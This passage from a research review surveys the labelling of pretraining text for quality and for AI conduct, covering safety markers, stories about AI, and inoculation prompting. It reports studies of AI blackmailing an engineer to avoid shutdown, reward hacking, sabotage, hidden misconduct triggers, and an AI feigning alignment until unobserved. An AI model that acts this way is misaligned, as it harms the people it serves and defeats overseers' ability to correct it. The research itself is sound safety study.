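On a separate collection of code, training with critiques raised the HumanEval score from 35.7 to 45.9 but lowered MBPP from 49.6 to 47.5. Cui and colleagues blame the rubric, which they designed for general text. It measures whether a document teaches well, but not whether a program is modular or fast. One of the representative critiques marks down a strong piece of code because it is "a functional code snippet, not an educational document".

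The labels also caused a naming problem on MBPP. Each question describes a function and shows an example test that calls it by name, such as find_Volume. When the prompt asked for "[high]", the model often used a more descriptive name, such as calculate_triangular_prism_volume. The test then failed because it called a function that didn't exist, and the score fell from 49.6 without a label to 21.8. The model used the wrong name in 58.3% of its answers, compared with 3.9% without a label. When it used the right name, it passed slightly more often than without a label.

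Cui and colleagues call this an artefact of the test. They changed the test to supply the function's first line, and all the other MBPP scores here use the changed version. The change makes it easier to measure programming skill, but the original prompt gave the function's name, and a programmer whose other code calls find_Volume would count the new name as a mistake. All five labels, including "[low]", lowered the score on the original test, so the long names seem to be the usual style of the labelled collections.

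Asking for the top grade also affected the style of the answers. On the code collection where few documents had earned "[high]", prompts with that label produced MBPP answers that averaged 1,474 characters, compared with 915 for "[medium-low]". More of the "[high]" answers failed because they relied on outside software that the test didn't provide. Cui and colleagues concede that their rubric "likely conflates conventionality with quality".

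### Why studies of quality scores disagree

The two metadata studies by Fan and colleagues, described in the previous section, found much smaller effects from quality scores.

| Study | Grades | Label in the test prompt | Ordinary model | Labelled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, first study | 3 | None | 46.7 | 46.6 |
| Fan and colleagues, first study | 3 | "Quality Score: 5" | 46.7 | 47.0 |
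| Fan and colleagues, later study | About 25 | None | 46.7 | 47.3 |
| Cui and colleagues | 5 | None | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| Cui and colleagues | 5 | Best of five | 46.8 | 53.1 |

The averages cover different tests, so only the differences within a row are comparable. Coarse grades had no effect in either team's experiments when the prompt contained no label, which supports the later study's conclusion that only fine grades speed up ordinary learning. The large gain appears when the prompt specifies a grade, but the studies differ in several ways in that setting. For example, Fan and colleagues' filtered collection contained only fairly good text, while Cui and colleagues had documents of every grade, which gave the model a wider range of quality to distinguish.

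The results also depend on the tests. Fan and colleagues measured knowledge, reading and common sense, mostly with multiple-choice questions. Cui and colleagues' labels also had little effect on such tests, raising the MMLU score by 1.9 points and lowering the RACE score by 0.8. Their gains came from tests that require the model to write out a solution or a program, where a request for careful work can affect every line.

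Cui and colleagues also trained their model to predict the label, while Fan and colleagues did not. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports that its model predicted descriptive labels for roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens and afterwards received them only as input. None of these studies isolates the effect of training a model to predict the labels.

In their later study, Fan and colleagues put the label after the document, so the model had to predict the grade from the text. Coarse grades raised the average to 47.1, while fine grades reached only 46.8. The model with fine grades predicted them very accurately, and the researchers suspect that it specialised in this at the expense of other skills. Its internal state was a slightly better guide to a document's quality than the coarse-grade model's, but a worse guide to the document's topic.

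A model given both the web address and the fine grade learned faster at first but ended up about level with the ordinary model. The address alone had reached 47.7. It carries some information about quality, since a simple classifier could predict a document's quality more easily from the internal state of a model trained with addresses. The site name and the rest of the address each gave part of the benefit, at 47.2 and 46.9.

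Researchers also still disagree about whether to discard low-graded text. Cui and colleagues and Mohri and colleagues found reasons to keep it, but *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that, for German, several passes through a small, strictly filtered set consistently beat a single pass through a larger, less strictly filtered one. However, the comparison gave the larger set only one pass, and the German models had no labels to help them tell good text from bad. Filtering may still be better for a developer with a small model and limited text.

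### Steering by features that nobody graded

With a single quality scale, a developer must choose one idea of good text before training begins. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to postpone that choice, so they labelled text with what it contains and let users decide later which contents they want.

Their labels came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing. They ran their training text through a small Google model, Gemma 3, and recorded which features were active in each short segment. With help from another language model, they discarded unclear features. They then merged similar features from the remainder and kept 844 groups, each with a description in words.

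Their own model, Mancelle-3B, received these features through a separate channel as it learned to predict each segment. The features came from the segment being predicted, so training encouraged the model to rely on them. The researchers also spliced the training text to make the preceding words less useful for predicting what came next. When generating text, the model predicts the features of the next segment and writes to match them, and a user can steer it by changing those features.

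The separate channel is meant to resist manipulation. A few Reddit-style sentences in the prompt can make an ordinary model write more like Reddit, but in Mancelle-3B, the prompt can't overwrite features that a user has set.

Castillo and colleagues tested this by steering models towards particular concepts and then letting an attacker add words to the prompt to remove those concepts. Against one automatic attacker, Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its score for expressing the concept, while Qwen2.5-3B, steered by an ordinary instruction, kept 26%. Pythia, an older model that the researchers had trained further to obey such instructions, kept 85%, so later training can give much of the same protection against this attack. A stronger attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, removed the concept in 21 of 47 cases for that version of Pythia and in 2 of 37 for Mancelle-3B. But attacks that wrote directly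 into Mancelle-3B's internal state removed most of the steering.

A smaller version with 400 million parameters also beat a model of nearly the same size trained on the same data, which makes it more likely that the design is responsible. However, Mancelle-3B scored lower on MMLU than Pythia without the steering training, at 35.0% compared with 38.6%. The researchers attribute this to having repeated their text nearly ten times. Labelling enough text to avoid the repetition would take about half as much computing as the pretraining.

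The tests measured whether a concept was present, and none of the 844 groups stands for good writing in general, so someone who wants better prose has to know which features make it better. Even translating a plain description into features is hard. Settings chosen by matching the words of a request to the group descriptions had almost no similarity to the settings that worked (0.03, where 1 is a perfect match), and a learned correction raised this only to 0.41.

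### Labels for literary merit

Fiction is harder to label for quality than mathematics or code because no test can check the result. In the online discussion *ideas for benchmarking llm creativity*, one commenter proposes labelling books by sales, literary awards, critical rankings and the opinions of good reviewers, and training a scoring model on those labels. For finer control, the commenter suggests putting several reviews before each book in the training text, so a user could later request a book by writing the review it should receive.

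The writer gwern rejects the idea of a single scale because people's tastes differ. In gwern's view, a score averaged over many raters favours whatever offends the fewest, however well a developer chooses the raters. Gwern asked the developer of a major image generator how much of its ratings data reflected individual raters' tastes, and the developer didn't know.

Research on literature gives some support to both sides. *Good Books are Complex Matters* (2024) compares lists of classics, prizes and ratings on the readers' site Goodreads, and warns that popularity, success and quality are difficult to separate. Prize committees are small, and Goodreads' early users, though numerous, were mostly native English speakers. In *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test* (2020), readers judged short passages without knowing the author or title. They rated two thrillers as more literary, and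 two literary novels as much less literary, than readers in an earlier survey had. Reputation and genre probably influenced the earlier ratings, although short passages also draw attention to style and away from plot.

Reviews could separate some of what a score combines. Suppose that of 100 novels with a score of 4, half have gripping plots and plain prose, and the other half have beautiful prose and thin plots. A user who asks for a 4 gets either kind half the time, but would get the second kind by asking for a novel whose reviewers admired the sentences and complained that nothing happened. Reviews can also expose a bad reason for a score. Some readers in the survey explained a low rating with remarks such as "It's a suspense novel". A model trained only on the scores would learn to associate suspense with poor writing. If it were also trained on the remarks, it could learn that those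 readers disliked the genre.

Gwern doubts that reviews would be enough. He thinks they would help only to the extent that the model learned individual reviewers' tastes from them, and that in that case developers should label text with the people who liked or disliked it. A user could then ask for work that a particular person would enjoy, which an average across people can't express.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes critiques as the richest form of feedback and a single score as the most compressed, but warns that a model trained on critiques may learn to follow wrong ones too. Cui and colleagues' critiques don't test how much the extra detail helps in matters of taste, because one judge wrote them all to one rubric and many of the prompts were general praise that a score of 5 could have replaced.

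## From labels for quality to labels for conduct, 2025 and 2026

Developers can try to label good behaviour as well as good prose. Korbak and colleagues did this in 2023 for offensive text, in a very small model. From 2025, researchers worked with larger models and more serious conduct, such as helping with crimes or deceiving the people in charge. Many hoped to give a model the values its makers intend, not just make it polite on request.

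The hopeful case starts with the argument in *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) that post-training suppresses harmful behaviour without removing it ("alignment is not unlearning"). On this view, later training can remove some risks but barely reaches those that the model absorbed early on. Children learn about violence and injustice from adults who explain what was wrong, and a model could likewise read about everything while the training text shows it which parts to imitate. This would give post-training a better starting point. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) add that without this, a model might pick up a bad goal early in post-training and feign good behaviour to protect it.

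The reasons for doubt come from how labels worked in pictures and code. A model learns from a label what the labeller rewarded, as illustration models did from vote-based tags, and the labeller's standard may differ from the one the developer had in mind. A model that produces "good" output on request has also learned a category without necessarily becoming committed to it, and it usually knows the "bad" category just as well because it learned to tell the two apart. An honest person, by contrast, stays honest without a reminder before each conversation and doesn't start lying because someone mentions a lie.

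### A tag for harmful text

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of web pages for safety, with 0 for the safest, and gave a short reason for each score. A smaller language model and a trained classifier then scored the rest. Each of these pages received the higher of the two scores, so that little harmful text would be missed.

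Most of the work went into changing the text itself. A language model rewrote moderately harmful pages so that they explained the harm. For example, it turned an archive page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth into a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. The most harmful pages became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and those dialogues became source material for moral lessons.

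The researchers also inserted a special marker for potentially unsafe content at a random 5% of positions in harmful passages, and never in safe text. Nobody uses this control token to request anything. As the trained model writes, a search program keeps several possible continuations. At each step, it discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker and keeps the most probable of the rest. A negative prompt steers an image generator in much the same way.

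All the models then received ordinary safety training, after which they refused nearly every harmful request. They then received a little more training, on school mathematics, which tends to weaken such refusals. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
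| With rewritten versions of moderately harmful pages | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |
| With the marker and the search program as well | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe than raw text did, probably because it had never learned to recognise harmful requests. The new content produced 18.8 points of the total improvement, and the marker and search program produced the remaining 11.6. That last gain depends on someone running the search, a separate program that applies the model's knowledge of what is harmful to its output.

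Maini and colleagues also tried adding the marker only in later training, and about 30% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with about 8% when they used it from the start. They conclude that such labels belong in pretraining. But the 8% appears to come from the full recipe, including the rewritten pages, while the model with the late marker had learned from ordinary web text. If so, the late marker lowered the rate from about 39% to 30%, and the early one lowered it from 20% to 8%. The early marker still did better, but by less than the gap between 30% and 8%.

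Some of the same researchers later studied timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained models on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, then added the rewritten and marked text. With the search program, the models trained with the marker from the beginning were safest. With ordinary generation, starting after 20% or 60% worked better. Models that started earlier also trained on more marked text in total, so their advantage with the search program may come from the amount of marked text rather than the timing.

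The answers to the report's three opening questions are mixed here. The labeller was a language model with a written rubric, so "unsafe" meant what that rubric covered, and taking the higher score pushed borderline pages into the unsafe group. The model did learn the distinction, since Sam and colleagues could separate safe from harmful text more cleanly in the internal activity of models trained early on the marker and the rewritten text. The supply of examples is the weak point for anyone interested in values, because both the training text and the tests dealt with people asking for harmful things and an assistant declining. Neither shows what a model would do if it had a chance to deceive its developers.

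### Stories about how AI behaves

*Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026) deals with that kind of conduct without labels. Tice and colleagues changed which stories about AI were in the training text. They didn't label the stories as good or bad, and users couldn't ask for one kind or the other. The method therefore resembles the choice of pages for WebText more than the "good" and "bad" tokens of 2023.

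Conditioning still happens by accident. A prompt that begins "You are an AI assistant" draws on whatever the model has read about AI assistants, just as "trending on ArtStation" drew on whatever pictures carried those words. Tice and colleagues call the resulting mixture of good and bad conduct the model's alignment prior.

They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most text about AI, which was about 9% of the collection. The other two were trained on the ordinary text with about 1% invented documents added, such as news articles, lectures and film plots. The AIs in these documents behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

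Each test question described a dilemma with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. The invented documents covered the dilemmas from the articles and podcasts but not those from the textbook.

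| Training text | Bad choices, dilemmas with matching documents | Bad choices, textbook dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers presented the two actions in both orders, so a model guessing at random would choose the bad one 50% of the time. The ordinary model's 45% may reflect no strong preference. The bad stories brought the model to about the level of guessing on one set of dilemmas and had no effect on the other. This is weak evidence that stories about rogue AI make models go rogue, while the evidence that good stories help is much stronger.

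The improvement is surprisingly large given how little text produced it. The blocked terms had picked out about 46.5 billion tokens, and the good documents added 5 billion. If the model had averaged over everything it had read about AI, and the AI in every new document chose well, bad choices would have fallen from 45% to about 41%. The new documents evidently influenced the model far more than their share of the text would suggest, presumably because they described the same sort of dilemma as the questions. The textbook dilemmas were new to the model, but the same language model had written them in the same two-option form.

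Some of the effect survived post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time and the model trained on good stories 9%. The model trained on bad stories also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour can make it easier for later training to target. Adding the good stories only in the last 1% of training before post-training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, with bad choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2%. Scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 points on average.

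The study had no labels, so Claude Opus 4.5 in effect acted as the labeller by deciding which action counted as good, based on what writers on AI safety had said. The models clearly learned to pick the action Claude favoured, but they were too weak for a test of whether they would behave that way during a long task with tools and real consequences.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes an experiment on a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of the same documents during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. It trained a second copy on the bad stories and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, without any safety training.

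On the two-option dilemmas, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. In conversations less similar to the stories, good and bad stories had about the same effect, and both models did at least as well as the model given neither. On one set of difficult ethical questions, the model given bad stories did better than the one given good stories. On tasks in which a model acts on its own, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

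OpenAI suggests that the stories may have helped by making misconduct a familiar subject, regardless of how they ended. It also suggests that the models may have become better at noticing when they were being tested. Either explanation would weaken the case that the model learned from the good characters' example.

### Reasons as well as examples

Anthropic had more success with a different kind of document. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used stories about admirable AIs and texts about the company's constitution, which describes the character and values it wants its model Claude to have. In one test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, a large set of these documents lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefit of constitution documents lasted through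 reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

The same researchers compared examples of good conduct with explanations of it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant passed up a chance to misbehave, in situations much like those in the tests. This lowered the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A set of conversations one tenth the size worked equally well, although in these the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Advice about other people's problems shouldn't have helped so much if the model had learned only to refuse in situations like those in its training examples.

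This is the best support for the hopeful case, and it suggests that bare labels leave out something important. A "good" token marks an example as good without giving the reason, much as a score of 4 could go to either a gripping novel or a beautifully written one. But here too a labeller, Claude, set the standard by rewriting the answers to fit the constitution. Leaving out that step raised the misconduct rate from about 1% to 19%. So the new model learned Claude's reading of the constitution, and would have learned any mistakes in it too.

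Kutasov and colleagues also report two results that favour the doubtful case. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models don't fully identify with the character they learned about. The name "Claude" seems to work partly as a label for good conduct that a model can describe without entirely adopting. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

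The OpenAI and Anthropic results don't directly contradict each other. OpenAI's documents mostly showed an AI choosing one of two actions, while Anthropic's also explained principles and showed characters thinking. OpenAI's reinforcement learning had nothing to do with safety, while Anthropic's did. Either difference could explain why the effect faded in one case and lasted in the other.

### What a model loses when text about AI disappears

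Developers might remove most text about AI from training data because doing so made bad choices less common. Critics object that this would also change what a model infers from its own actions. Suppose a model earns a reward in training by exploiting a flaw in a programming test. A model that has read about such flaws can treat this as a common quirk of imperfect tests, while one that hasn't may take it as evidence that it is the kind of AI that cheats, and behave accordingly elsewhere. Filtering might therefore make a model less likely to cheat in the first place, but make the consequences worse if it does.

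Some evidence suggests that implications matter this much. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises work by Anthropic researchers on this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking. Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers first trained the model on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad character, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

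Tice and colleagues largely accept the point. They don't recommend general filtering, because adding good stories to unfiltered text worked better than filtering, and doing both made little further difference. The good stories often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, and the filtered training data probably contained no such decisions. They would still consider removing some material, such as details of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because it could help a model detect when it is being monitored. A model with no knowledge of AI risk would also be a poor assistant to people who study that risk.

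A related worry is that training text drawn from popular pages may exaggerate how badly AI systems behave, because frightening predictions about AI spread further online than reassuring ones. This would repeat the earlier problem with karma, since readers share a story for being alarming as well as for being right. Tice and colleagues used the web collection from *DataComp-LM*, whose filter had learned partly from a Reddit forum. Their filtered model's lower score is consistent with this worry, but they didn't measure how widely any text had spread, so the score doesn't show that popularity is the cause.

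Adding cheerful stories about AI to balance the alarming ones replaces a crowd's selection with a developer's. The resulting collection describes how the developer would like AI to behave, which isn't necessarily how it has behaved so far. In principle, labels would avoid this problem, because the developer could keep every story and mark the conduct in it as good or bad, and the model would still have an accurate record.

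### Naming a trait so that the model doesn't learn it

Inoculation prompting instead labels training data to make a model learn one feature of its examples and not another. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers used both Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations.

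They then repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" at the start of every example, and tested the model without that sentence. It answered in English, often in capital letters. When the sentence used in training was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitalizing everything.

Training changes a model more when the model gave the training text a low probability. The usual measure of this is surprise, −ln p, where p is that probability. Suppose a model would answer an English question in Spanish 0.1% of the time. A Spanish answer then has a surprise of 6.9, and training pushes strongly toward Spanish on all prompts. If the prompt has already asked for Spanish, the probability might be 99% and the surprise only 0.01, so the model has little left to learn about using Spanish. It still learns to write in capitals, because the prompt didn't ask for them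 and their surprise remains high. Korbak and colleagues' "bad" token may have protected their model in a similar way, by accounting for offensive text that would otherwise have changed the model's default output.

Tan and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, often starts to misbehave in general, for example by expressing hostility to humanity. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples nearly eliminated the general misbehaviour, while the model still learned to write insecure code. A sentence of similar length that didn't mention the fault had no such effect. The label has to describe what is wrong with the examples, so a developer who hasn't noticed a fault may not be able to inoculate against it.

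Tan and colleagues also trained a model on questions about art, music and books, with answers that expressed unusual preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The examples were harmless, yet the model began to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. The sentence about an evil assistant again reduced the problem, and the researchers infer that the model had associated the odd preferences with ill will. If they are right, a model may already treat unpopular taste as a sign of bad character, and a developer who rewards what most raters like could change the model's conduct as well as its taste.

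### Ordinary words that bring the behaviour back

A model that has learned to misbehave in certain contexts can still do so when a prompt seems to match one of them. Tan and colleagues noticed that the prompt "You write secure code" could trigger general misconduct in a model they had inoculated, even though it asks for the opposite of the fault, insecure code.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied such triggers more systematically in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but fish had become an unintended label for malice. When "I feel bored on a road trip" became "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

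Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. With 90% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25.0% when the prompt told it to write its answer inside Python code. With only 20% insecure code, the rate for the Python prompt was still 22.3%. Training on 10,000 good conversations afterwards didn't remove the effect. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation also left triggers, though fewer when the model had written the training answers itself or when the answers included reasoning. They point out that all these methods reduce misconduct overall. However, a developer who runs only the standard tests may wrongly conclude that the misconduct is gone.

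A word that already has a meaning can easily resemble other words in a prompt, so a newly invented symbol might be a safer label. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried this with a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. Unlike earlier control tokens, their symbol got its meaning mainly from documents about it. According to these documents, the symbol marks a special mode in which AIs may misbehave so that researchers can study the results, and AIs behave normally outside that mode.

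After training the model on 300 million tokens of such documents, the researchers trained it to give dangerous advice, always with the symbol in its instructions. They then tested it without the symbol.

| Model and test prompt | Dangerous advice | Other misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No documents about the symbol, plain prompt | 49% | 41% |
| With the documents, plain prompt | 21% | 17% |
| With the documents, "sandbox mode" in the prompt | 38% | 27% |
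| With the documents, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| With the documents, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The documents more than halved the misconduct, and the model still picked up harmless features of the training answers, such as writing in German. But the ordinary word "quarantine", which wasn't the symbol, undid the whole reduction in dangerous advice. None of these words had any effect before the model had learned to give dangerous advice. The model had associated the misconduct with the general idea of a special mode, which many prompts could suggest.

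Standard inoculation prompting worked better than the symbol against dangerous advice and about as well against other misconduct. In one set of reinforcement-learning runs, the symbol was more reliable, but the researchers couldn't get consistent results with smaller or larger models. More documents didn't always help. With 1.8 billion tokens, dangerous advice rose to 38%, perhaps because the model retained the stories of misconduct better than the condition attached to them.

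Documents in which the symbol made an AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge also reduced misconduct, but by less. Part of the benefit therefore came from teaching the model that a separate mode existed, regardless of what the AI did in that mode. The random strings that replaced web addresses had similarly helped by keeping different kinds of text apart. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the method isn't ready for developers to rely on heavily in their safety plans.

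### Two labellers who agree in training

None of these tests can fully separate a learned value from a learned label, because in most of them the two would lead to the same behaviour. A better experiment would use two labellers who agree about every training example but disagree about some new cases. One might call an answer good if it is honest, and the other if it pleases the person who asked. The developer would train only on answers that are both honest and pleasing, or neither, and then ask the model for good answers to questions where the truth is unwelcome.

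Bayes' rule shows why such a test is necessary. Let A and B stand for the two possible meanings of "good":

p(A|labels) / p(B|labels) = [p(A) / p(B)] × [p(labels|A) / p(labels|B)]

Both labellers would have produced the same labels, so the last factor is 1. The labels don't change the odds between honesty and flattery, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't either. How the model handles an unwelcome truth depends on everything else it has learned.

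The researchers could also give a second model the same labelled answers plus documents explaining that "good" means honest. If only that model told unwelcome truths, the documents would have taught it something the labels did not. The researchers would then remove the request for a good answer, and finally ask for a flattering one. A model that had learned honesty only as a category would be honest only when the prompt called for it.

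Researchers have run parts of this. Tan and colleagues came close to the first part by training a model on answers that were always both in Spanish and in capital letters, then testing the two features separately. One sentence decided which feature the model kept. In another experiment, they first taught a model that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked almost as well as the direct instruction about Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than the one about capitals. What a model already knows can therefore determine what it learns from ambiguous examples, though not reliably. Spanish and capitals also don't conflict, so the model never had to choose between them as it would between honesty and flattery.

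The question about what "you" think and what "Claude" thinks is closer to the last part. It compares a model's knowledge of a set of values with the values it presents as its own, and the two differed. But the comparison relies on the model's answers about its beliefs, which may not match what it does.

The same equation applies to a more serious pair of possibilities, an AI that means well and one that only pretends to until it is sure nobody is testing it. Both would act alike in every training story about a well-behaved AI, so those stories don't change the relative odds of the two. One possible answer is to add stories set long after an AI's release, in which it has had many chances to seize power and has taken none. Each of these stories is evidence against a pretender that would take an early chance, but not against one that waits for a situation the stories never describe.
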